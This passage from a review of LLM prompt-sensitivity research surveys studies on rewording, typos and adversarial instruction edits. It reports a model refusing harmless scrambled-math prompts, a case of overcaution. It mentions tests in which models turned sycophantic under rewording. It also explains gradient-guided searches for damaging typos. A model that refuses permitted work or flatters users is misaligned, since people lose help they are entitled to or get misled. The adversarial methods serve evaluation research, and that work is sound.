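The edits to layout and order described so far leave most of the words unchanged. A tester can also reword either the instruction or the questions. The instruction, such as the top line of the film prompt, appears before every question, so a poor rewording can lower the score on the whole dataset. If the tester rewords each question separately, good and bad effects may cancel out in the average, but there is a greater risk of losing a detail that the answer depends on. The benchmark RobustAlpacaEval rewords instruction and question together.

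### Hundreds of instructions for one task

Mizrahi and colleagues ran the largest early test of reworded instructions, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. They had GPT-3.5 write new instructions by rephrasing an existing one, by describing the task and then writing instructions from that description, or by splitting this second method into three separate calls.

After the hand check, they had an average of 240 instructions per task for LMentry, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter. They had 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning problems. For 14 other tasks, they used 7 to 12 instructions that people had written after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them. The main comparison covered 16 open models, all now obsolete, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters.

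The ranking of the models often changed with the instruction. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when the ranking is identical under every instruction, was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another.

Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of instructions whose rankings mostly contradicted each other. A task needs only one such pair to be counted, and 175 instructions form more than 15,000 pairs, so $W$ is a better guide to the usual level of disagreement.

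Some of the largest differences came from changing a single word or adding quotation marks.

| Edit to the instruction | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "does not contain the letter" → "does not have the letter" | Falcon 7B | 81% | 19% |
| The same edit | Flan-T5-XXL | 62% | 88% |
| "excludes the letter" → "lacks the letter" | Flan-T5-large | 54% | 12% |
| The same edit | Flan-T5-XL | 19% | 81% |
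| Quotation marks around two words to compare ("Which one is longer?") | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 70% |
| The same marks ("Which word has a greater number of letters?") | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 24% |

The word "lacks" greatly lowered the score of one Flan-T5 model and greatly raised that of a larger one, so these results don't show which word works better in general. They are also extreme cases picked by hand from a small test. The letter task has only 26 questions, and Falcon went from 21 correct answers to 5. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but it could easily explain a change of three or four answers.

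In a smaller experiment with four OpenAI models, the benchmark's own instruction beat the estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, it scored 21 points higher on average. A published score can therefore be higher than what users get with their own instructions. It can also be too low, because the best paraphrase usually beat the benchmark's instruction. With text-davinci-002, the best paraphrase scored above 90% on eight of the ten tasks.

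### Which summary to report

Given hundreds of scores for one model on one task, Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who is asking. A developer who builds a product around a fixed instruction can try many and keep the best, so the maximum is what matters. A company that releases a model for general use should report the average, because it doesn't control what people will write. For a platform that offers many different tasks, they propose a combination:

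$$\text{combined}=\text{maximum}\times\bigl(1-(\text{maximum}-\text{average})\bigr).$$

On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. Multiplying the best score by one minus the gap between the two gives $0.74\times0.43\approx0.32$. Its best score tied for first among the models, but someone using an untested instruction would have found the model nearly useless. Across LMentry, models built on Meta's original LLaMA did about as well as models built on Google's T5 with their best instructions, but worse on average because many instructions brought their scores close to zero.

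The maximum score across instructions tends to be too optimistic. When hundreds of instructions are tested on a few dozen questions, the best one comes out ahead partly by luck, and Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the result on new questions.

### Instructions that the model saw in training

"Lacks" might work where "excludes" fails because it appeared more often in the model's training data. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested this on models whose instruction-tuning data is public. They collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students in language technology and compared them with instructions from the training collections. The scores below are averages over MMLU and 14 BIG-bench tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

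| Model | Instructions from training | New instructions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

Sun and colleagues report an average loss of more than five points, but the losses in this table average 3.8. The losses varied widely. On MMLU no model lost more than 2.2 points, while Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks that involve sorting texts into several classes. Scores also varied more from one instruction to another when the instructions were new. For Flan-T5-11B on BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points.

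This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the instructions from training were general ones, such as "Pick one category for the following text", while the students mostly wrote for a particular task. In a second, more informative experiment, Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5-11B instructions from its training that belonged to the wrong task but asked for the same kind of answer. On average over seven datasets, the model did better with these wrong instructions than with correct ones it had never seen. It probably took little from the instruction beyond the form of the answer, and inferred the task from the question and its options.

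The performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Adding one solved example to the prompt narrowed the gap slightly.

Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by training a short series of vectors placed in front of every prompt. They left the model's own parameters unchanged and penalised any difference between the model's output probabilities for an instruction and for a GPT-4 paraphrase of it. With new instructions, Alpaca-7B gained 2.1 points on MMLU and 3.7 on BIG-bench, and Flan-T5-3B gained 0.4 and 1.8. Simply training all the parameters on the same paraphrases made both models worse.

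### Estimating scores over many templates

Running every question with every template is too expensive for most testers. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a way to estimate all the scores from a small share of the runs. Their method, PromptEval, borrows from the statistics of school exams, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the templates take the place of the pupils. If $\theta_j$ is the quality of template $j$ and $\beta_i$ the difficulty of question $i$, the chance of a correct answer is

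$$P(s_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}.$$

A template with $\theta=1$ has a 73% chance on a question with $\beta=0$ and a 27% chance on one with $\beta=2$. For a template with $\theta=0$, the chances are 50% and 12%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which pairs of template and question to run. PromptEval repeatedly takes a template with the fewest runs so far and gives it one of the least-used questions, so that no template or question goes short.
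2. Find the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. In its simple form this is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy from its real results where they exist and from the predicted probabilities $\hat p_{ij}$ everywhere else:

$$\hat A_j=\frac1N\Bigl(\sum_{i\text{ tested}}s_{ij}+\sum_{i\text{ untested}}\hat p_{ij}\Bigr).$$

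4. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest and read off any point of the distribution.

With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template is tested on only two questions, which reveal almost nothing about it on their own. The estimates improve if each one also draws on results from similar templates. Polo and colleagues therefore describe each template by features, such as its punctuation or a list of 25 numbers that summarises its text, and make $\theta$ depend on those features.

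The PromptEval paper suggests reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated these percentiles over 100 templates with about as much computation as running the test twice. In most cases 200 single-question runs were enough for an accurate median, but the extremes needed more.

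The formula assumes that a better template is better on every question, but real templates often help on some questions and hurt on others, as the table of four questions and three prompts in the first section illustrated. PromptEval can still estimate averages over a dataset well, but it is poorly suited to finding the worst case for each question.

Polo and colleagues also ran 100 templates in full on MMLU with 15 open models. They generated the templates by Sclar and colleagues' method, so the results reflect layout more than wording. Within a single subject, the spread was about 10 points for most models, or roughly 25 questions out of 250. The spread in average accuracy across all 57 subjects was much smaller, evidently because templates that helped in one subject tended to hurt in another. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. These stable overall results don't ensure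 stable performance for a developer who needs a model for only one subject.

In another experiment they reworded the instructions of a model judge instead of those of the models under test. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers of four similar models under 100 versions of its instructions, and the models' ranking changed in 36% of the versions. Researchers who use a model judge to avoid the problems of string matching therefore get results that can depend on the wording of the judge's prompt.

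### Changing the wording and everything else

Most studies change one feature of a prompt and hold the rest fixed, so an apparent effect of wording may exist only with one particular format. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) changed five features together in multiple-choice tests: 13 instructions, 7 separators between the options, 6 kinds of option label, 6 option orders, and the presence or absence of solved examples. This gives 6,552 combinations. The study applied these combinations to 7,800 questions and published some 250 million answers from small open models in the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. The work took about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, which helps explain the interest in methods like PromptEval.

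To isolate the effect of wording, Habba and colleagues averaged each instruction's accuracy over all combinations of the other features. For Mistral 7B, these averages still differed by 8 points. Each average covers about 500 combinations, so a lucky format can't explain the gap.

Their most dramatic figure is for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, where OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99%. This range probably comes more from the model preferring certain answer positions than from wording or format. One of the option orders places the correct answer first in every question. With that order, a model that always chose the first option would score 100% without reading the text, and it would score close to 0% if the correct answer always came elsewhere.

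Habba and colleagues used the data to compare ways of choosing a prompt on a limited budget. Picking the best value of each feature separately, by its average over all the prompts tried, worked better than keeping the single highest-scoring prompt, which became a reliable choice only after tens of millions of answers. This seems to contradict Voronov and colleagues, who found that a template's good parts can't be picked one at a time. Picking features separately probably worked better, even if the parts don't combine perfectly, because an average over many prompts is more reliable than one prompt's score, which may be high by luck.

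Adding solved examples reduced sensitivity but was far from removing it, and on some datasets it barely helped.

A model sometimes answered every version of a question incorrectly, and Habba and colleagues propose this as a definition of an inherently hard question. Simple ignorance would not explain such failures, because a model guessing among four options would be right about a quarter of the time. A model that fails in thousands of versions must keep choosing the same wrong answer, or the answer key must be wrong.

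### New words and new sentence structure

Some kinds of paraphrase might change a model's answers more than others. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 kinds on five open models from spring 2024, rewording the instructions for 120 tasks but not the questions. The kinds fall into six groups, including changes to vocabulary, sentence structure and word form (such as replacing "should" with "must").

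Paraphrasing usually changed scores only slightly, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87% across all paraphrases. Changes to vocabulary and sentence structure produced similar median gains, at 1.26% and 1.19% respectively. For some combinations of model and task, scores changed much more, in either direction. Changing word forms in the summarisation instructions raised the score of Command R+ (104 billion parameters) by 23.6% and lowered that of Llama 3 8B by 16.4%.

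Wahle and colleagues emphasise that Llama 3 8B could gain 21.1% if it always received its best paraphrase, enough to overtake the 70-billion-parameter version. As with Mizrahi and colleagues' maximum, part of this gain is luck, because it comes from picking the best of 26 paraphrases with 200 questions per task. Some of the paraphrases also did more than reword. In one of the paper's examples, "Determine how people feel about this text" became "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral". The new version lists the permitted answers, which probably helps explain why it worked better.

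They also checked whether successful paraphrases were closer to text the models might have seen in training. They searched a web collection of 350 billion tokens for the nearest match to each instruction and found no general link between closeness and accuracy. This doesn't refute Sun and colleagues, who compared instructions from the tuning collections, where a model learns what instructions look like. The length of an instruction and the number of words changed also didn't predict whether a paraphrase would help.

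In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on reworded questions, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two new versions of each question. One version replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but changed the grammar, for instance from active to passive, after a parsing program had checked which changes each sentence allowed.

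| Average loss over 23 models | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), overlap with the correct answer in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (clinical cases), points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of language. Their own example casts doubt on this reading of the MMLU result. The original question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, that option becomes "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The original terms are names of psychological theories, and a student who had learned them would also be confused by the substitutes. The rewriting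 model had instructions to keep technical terms, but evidently didn't always follow them. Some of the 7.72 points therefore reflect lost information rather than sensitivity to wording.

The same problem may explain why larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84, but less on the other two tests. A model that doesn't know the term "hierarchy of needs" does no worse when synonyms replace it. Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, dropped by only 0.9 points, while GPT-5-mini, which scored 80.0%, dropped by 9.3.

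The models mostly kept their ranks in the tests by Kostić and colleagues, who nevertheless also call leaderboards brittle. Kendall's $\tau$ between the original and reworded rankings was 0.98 or higher on MMLU and between 0.87 and 0.93 on the other tests. Even 0.87 means that only about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed order. Some models moved further, such as GPT-OSS-120b, which rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD when the sentence structure changed. Rewording every question seems to damage the scores more than the ranking, roughly the opposite of what Mizrahi and colleagues found for reworded instructions on LMentry. The models they tested, however, were much weaker and often failed to follow an instruction at all.

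### Opinions and conduct

Researchers also put questions to models that have no correct answer, such as items from political surveys, and treat the replies as evidence of a model's values. Accuracy is meaningless here, so Kamal and colleagues measured whether a model stuck to its own answer. If $n_i(y)$ of the $N_i$ versions of question $i$ receive answer $y$, consistency is the share of the most common answer:

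$$C_i=\frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}.$$

Researchers compared three factual tests with three sets of belief-style questions: the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with random sampling switched off.

| Kind of edit | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% | 92.8% |
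| Spelling errors | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| New option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Format | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Option order | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Average | 84.9% | 78.7% |

Belief-style questions gave less consistent answers than the other kind under every type of edit, but rewording mattered less than format. The gap was almost zero for synonyms, 5 points for paraphrases and 13 points for format changes. The option-order figures are doubtful for the reason given in the previous section, but the overall finding doesn't depend on them. Excluding them reduces the average gap from 6.2 to 4.6 points.

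Survey answers also lie on a scale, but this measure treats a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a shift from "agree" to "disagree". Some of the extra inconsistency may therefore be small shifts that would hardly change a model's political profile. Either way, researchers should follow Kamal and colleagues' advice and check that an answer survives a change of wording and format before describing it as a model's belief.

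Rewording may also change the results of tests of how models behave, which developers use to judge whether a model is safe to release. In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days investigating this. They made 26 variations of each prompt, with changes ranging from typos to tone, and tried them on 14 models of widely differing ability. Other models judged the replies for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

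The results were noisy and supported neither of the participants' expectations, that more capable models would be steadier and that deeper changes would matter more than typos. But with only two or three original prompts per test and four runs of each variation, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate trend. The clearest sign of a real effect came from the sycophancy test, where nearly every model's responses varied more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

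Presenting the situation as hypothetical was the only variation with a consistent effect. It made the models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, although a few weak Llama models account for most of the difference by capability. This edit may not preserve meaning, because a question about an imaginary case is a slightly different request, and a model could reasonably give less weight to the consequences of a flattering answer.

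## Typos and adversarial edits

Typing errors fall at random, often on words that hardly matter. An adversarial edit can look exactly like a typing error, but a program chose it by trying many possible errors and keeping the most damaging one. Testing a model with random typos therefore shows roughly how much careless typing hurts its answers, while testing it with adversarial typos shows how badly it can do when the errors fall in the wrong places.

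Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, compared random typos with typos chosen by search. They put four typos into each question and measured average accuracy on school mathematics, BIG-bench Hard and MMLU.

| Model | No typos | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
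| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Random typos cost at most 2.6 points, and chosen ones cost between 8 and 12. The search adds one typo at a time:

1. Find the words in the question that most affect the probability of a fixed reply, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The program reads this from the model's gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each word would change that probability.
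2. Make a batch of candidates, each with one random typo in one of those words: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. Keep the candidate that makes the fixed reply most probable, and start again from the new text.

The program never checks whether the model's answer is right, so it needs no answer key. Typos that make this apology more likely evidently also make the model's real answers worse. With eight typos, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 43.7% to 19.2%.

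The search needs access to the model's internals, which companies like OpenAI don't provide, so Gan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models with typos they had chosen to mislead Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5 lost 6 to 9 points on average, depending on the test, and GPT-4 lost 2 to 4. But eight typos lowered GPT-4's score on 100 school mathematics problems from 88% to 81%, and nobody had searched for the typos that would hurt it most. Gan and colleagues' conclusion that typos have a negligible influence on GPT-4 is therefore too strong.

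Jailbreak attacks also search for prompts that make a model fail, but they test whether it produces forbidden output, not whether it answers a question incorrectly.

### PromptRobust

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first released as PromptBench, to test edits to the instruction instead of the question. If $P$ is the instruction, $\delta$ the edit, and $x$ a question with correct answer $y$, the search looks for

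$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal C}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\mathcal L\bigl[f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that rises as the answers get worse. The set $\mathcal C$ contains the permitted edits, such as those that keep the new instruction similar enough to the old one by an automatic measure.

Zhu and colleagues adapted seven existing attack programs, which work at four levels. Each example below starts from an instruction asking a "mathematics instructor" to "calculate the answer" to a problem. The last column gives the average share of the original score that each program removed.

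| Level | Program | Example of the edit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger | "instructor" → "instructorr" | 21% |
| Characters | DeepWordBug | "answer" → "answex" | 17% |
| Words | TextFooler | "answer" → "address" | 31% |
| Words | BertAttack | "answer" → "sum" | 33% |
| Sentences | CheckList | Adding "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| Sentences | StressTest | Adding "and false is not true" | 11% |
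| Meaning | Translation | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

The programs that edit characters and words need only the model's output. They delete each word in turn to find the ones that matter most, replace those with typos or near-synonyms, and keep the versions that lower the score. This took about 100 passes through the dataset for each instruction, so Zhu and colleagues used samples of the test questions.

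The other levels require little searching. CheckList adds one of 50 random strings, and StressTest adds an irrelevant phrase. Zhu and colleagues created what they call the semantic level by having GPT-4 write instructions in six languages, including Chinese and Arabic, and machine-translating them into English, which produced ordinary paraphrases with traces of the original language.

### The performance drop rate

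The 13 datasets use different scores, so Zhu and colleagues report each loss as a share of the original score. For an attack $A$ on instruction $P$, the performance drop rate is

$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\mathcal M\bigl[f([A(P),\,x]),\,y\bigr]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\mathcal M\bigl[f([P,\,x]),\,y\bigr]},$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the score for one answer, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In one experiment, GPT-4 averaged 66.9% over five language tests with clean instructions and 57.8% with TextBugger's typos. The rate is $1-57.8/66.9\approx0.14$, although accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points. The rate is negative if the edit helps. On film reviews in the same experiment, CheckList's random string raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.5% to 69.6%, which gives −0.10.

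The paper's best-known result is an average loss of 39% from word-level edits. That figure appears in the introduction, but the results section gives 33%, which is close to the 31% and 33% in the table above.

The average also hides very large differences between models:

| Model | Average rate, all programs | BertAttack only |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
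| Flan-T5-large (0.8B) | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Zhu and colleagues excluded three other models because they did so badly even with clean instructions, but some of Vicuna's scores were hardly better. Vicuna averaged 21% on film reviews with two possible labels. Guessing would score about 50%, so it must often have replied with neither label. Its average drop rate on this task was 0.83, which is a loss of about 17 points from 21% but would be a loss of 77 points from ChatGPT's 93%. An average that treats these losses as equal is a poor guide to how a competent model responds to edits.

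There is a different reason to be cautious about GPT-4's low rate. Attacking GPT-4 directly was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues reused the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT. They also attacked only the three best of every ten instructions. Those instructions' scores were probably partly due to luck, so some of the measured loss could have appeared without any attack.

Some of the lowest scores look like failures to give a valid answer. With instructions edited by TextFooler, GPT-4 scored 2% on film reviews and 0% on a test of whether one text implies another, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhu and colleagues also found replies such as "None of the above choices" when the prompt asked for a positive or negative label.

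Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the average rate from about 0.33 to 0.21, perhaps because the model can work out the task from the examples when the instruction is damaged.

### Whether the edits preserve meaning

Replacing "answer" with "address" turns an instruction into nonsense, and replacing it with "sum" could change the task. To check how common such cases were, Zhu and colleagues asked five people to compare 100 edited instructions with the originals. The raters judged that at least 85% of the edited instructions kept the same meaning. The researchers left out sentence-level edits, reasoning that these only add text to the end.

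The raters were sometimes lenient, as when they accepted an instruction to resolve a "mathematical answer" instead of a "mathematical question". But they rejected one that told the model to "pause between" positive and negative, where the original told it to choose.

An 85% pass rate is also less reassuring for edits chosen by search than for random ones. The search keeps edits that lower the score, and destroying the instruction lowers it a lot, so the rejected 15% could account for much more than 15% of the damage. Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the unacceptable instructions, though the raters had seen only 100 of the 4,788 in the benchmark. BertAttack's average rate fell only from 0.33 to 0.31, but it fell further on some datasets, such as from 0.40 to 0.28 on the test of whether one text implies another. Bad edits therefore inflate the results somewhat but don't account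 for most of the loss.

Deliberately chosen typos in the question raise the same problem. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, the answer option "Time-bound" becomes "Tie-bound", which is a different word. In school mathematics problems, their program edited words such as "two", "each" and "total" unusually often. A reader can usually still guess the intended word, but a wrong guess about one of these changes the answer. Cao and colleagues' benchmark avoids such cases by using fluent paraphrases and taking the lowest score across them.

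### Transfer between models and the attention analysis

If a bad instruction works against every model, an attacker or tester can find it on a cheap model and reuse it on an expensive one. In *PromptRobust*, bad instructions transferred only weakly between models. BertAttack's worst instructions for Flan-T5-large had a drop rate of 0.18 on ChatGPT, about half the 0.34 from attacking ChatGPT directly. Its worst instructions for ChatGPT had a drop rate of only 0.05 on Flan-T5-large.

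Some transferred instructions improved performance. Those chosen against Flan-UL2 had an average rate of −0.70 on Vicuna, meaning Vicuna's score rose by 70%. Its starting score was low, so the gain may not be many points.

Gan and colleagues' typos transferred much better between models. Typos chosen to cause errors in Mistral-7B also lowered Vicuna-33B's score by almost 10 points. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a typo in a question can hide information that any model needs, whereas a model can often do the task without a clear instruction.

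Zhu and colleagues also looked at which words the model relied on. They scored each word by its gradient, then checked the scores by deleting words and measuring how much the loss changed. With a clean instruction, the model relied mainly on words such as "lazy", which correctly pointed to a negative review. After a typo turned "Determine" into "Qetermine", the model focused more on the misspelled word and less on "awful" in the review, and it got the label wrong.

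These examples show that the edit and the shift of focus occur together, but they don't show that the shift causes the error. Zhu and colleagues picked them from cases where the attack succeeded. They also report a case where adding "and true is true" made the model focus more on the right words and corrected its answer.

### Typing errors in models of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly use random errors, which are closer to what users type. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one error into 10% of the words in each prompt. Each error either replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, as in "expkains", or swapped two letters, as in "meltde". They averaged accuracy over four tests: yes/no questions about a passage, physical common sense, choosing the right continuation of a text, and school mathematics.

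| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The losses are surprisingly large for random errors, and they grew when GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the problem. But the OpenAI models answered only 100 questions per test, so the extra loss of about 5 points from neighbouring-key typos is about 22 questions out of 400. The results are good evidence that reasoning doesn't remove the effect, but weaker evidence that it makes the effect worse.

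Many of the errors also changed the problem, because the program could alter numbers. If "15 apples" becomes "51 apples", a model that calculates with 51 has answered the question it was given, but the test marks it wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined 237 cases in which an open model had solved a mathematics problem before the program swapped characters in it. When a swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. The 33% figure is the better measure of sensitivity to typos, and it is still high.

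The position of typos also matters in ordinary words. In another experiment, each mathematics problem contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the part needed for the solution lowered scores by 21 points, while swapping letters in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. This helps explain why searching for damaging typos is so much more effective than adding them at random.

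In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added typos with MulTypo, a program that imitates real typing. It picks neighbouring keys, makes more errors in long words, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. They deliberately left numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or as words. In a test, English readers found MulTypo's sentences natural about twice as often as sentences with purely random errors.

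One study tested 18 open models in 12 languages. When the number of typos equaled 10% of the number of words, English scores changed little. The Gemma family gained 2.0%, while OLMo lost 3.0% and Qwen lost 5.6%. Losses were often larger in other languages, reaching 17.5% for Qwen in Bengali. Adding more solved examples to the prompt didn't reduce the loss, although it did in *PromptRobust*, probably because examples can clarify a damaged instruction but can't restore a damaged question.

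The kind of typo had a particularly large effect in mathematics. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested a small Gemma model on the same problems, adding typos from MulTypo, typos from Wikipedia's edit history, or random errors not based on keyboard layout.

| Accuracy on mathematics | MulTypo | Wikipedia | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% typo rate | 53.8% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| 40% typo rate | 42.7% | 36.2% | 26.0% |
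| 70% typo rate | 38.8% | 16.4% | 12.0% |

They suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones appeared in their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Wikipedia edits are real and still did far more damage than MulTypo at the highest rate. Some of those edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning. MulTypo's rule of leaving numbers unchanged may also partly explain why it did less damage.

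*Brittlebench* (2026) reports performance losses of up to about 21% from meaning-preserving edits, which include typos. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports what it calls preliminary evidence that a typo in every second, third or fourth word lowered the accuracy of three models on legal questions, though denser typos didn't always do more harm.

### Why a typo does more harm than extra words

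Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" changed accuracy by less than 2 points in all their main tests at the 10% rate. Added length therefore does not explain the harm from typos. The researchers attribute that harm to how a model splits text into tokens. A familiar word may be a single token, but a misspelling often splits into several unusual tokens, from which the model has to work out the meaning.

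They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of nearly equal length. Accuracy on school mathematics was 69.4% with clean prompts, 68.6% with fillers and 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors. Swapped letters broke up just as many words as neighbouring-key errors, yet accuracy was 68.2%, so the number of unusual pieces a typo creates doesn't determine the damage on its own. The small drop from swapped letters is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which swaps at the same rate lowered the same model's score by 28 points.

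The study also offers a better test of the attention explanation from *PromptRobust*. Attention determines how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. Broken words received a disproportionate share of it. In one mathematics problem, they received 67% of the attention, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues then ran four open models on misspelled problems while restoring the attention pattern from the clean version, the original content of the tokens, or both. Restoring attention alone significantly lowered accuracy in three models, and restoring content alone significantly raised it in only one. Restoring both recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four. Distraction is therefore only part of the explanation, because attention to the right token doesn't help if the typo has still corrupted its content.

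Correcting the text beforehand was unreliable as well. With Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos on the yes/no questions but increased the loss from swapped letters. Spell-checkers also cannot detect swapped digits, such as 51 for 15. When the model itself rewrote the prompt, accuracy on the yes/no questions fell from 73% to 13%, because the rewriting changed the passage that contained the answer.

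### Scrambled mathematics problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much heavier changes. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and transformed the text in 13 ways. Some are fairly mild, such as putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, write the text up and down the columns of a grid, or alternate the letters of two problems.

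A short program can reverse every transformation exactly, so no information is lost. The prompt explained each transformation in plain English, except for "not not", which needs no explanation. The model had to recover the original problem and then solve it.

| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
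| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The similar figures for Claude and Nemotron have different causes. Claude refused most of the prompts that required it to rearrange characters, and the benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around the model's rules, but they didn't test this. Nemotron attempted the problems, but on those written around the edge of a rectangle, it got none right despite producing an average of 27,000 tokens.

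A refusal fails a user who needs an answer, but it doesn't show that the change of format made the model worse at mathematics, because the model never attempted the problem. The user can also see that the request failed and try again with cleaner text, whereas a wrong answer caused by a typo looks like any other answer. Golikov and colleagues report refusals separately in their charts, which lets readers distinguish them from wrong answers.

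The heavy transformations also differ from small edits because they add work. Golikov and colleagues describe them as trivial for a person with pen and paper and say that they keep the difficulty constant. The mathematics stays the same, but having to separate two problems letter by letter first makes the task longer and adds chances for error. A wrong answer could come from the decoding, the mathematics or reaching the 32,000-token limit, since decoding uses some of those tokens.

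The results suggest that decoding the text was often the obstacle. On the same 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. All the models did fairly well on the transformations that replaced or added words. One of these, "not not", is the closest of the 13 transformations to the small edits that users make by accident.

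## Worst-case performance across equivalent prompts

A person can type a clear, correctly spelled question and still get a bad answer that a different wording would have avoided. The spread between templates may not reflect this risk at all, as the table of four questions and three prompts in the first section shows.

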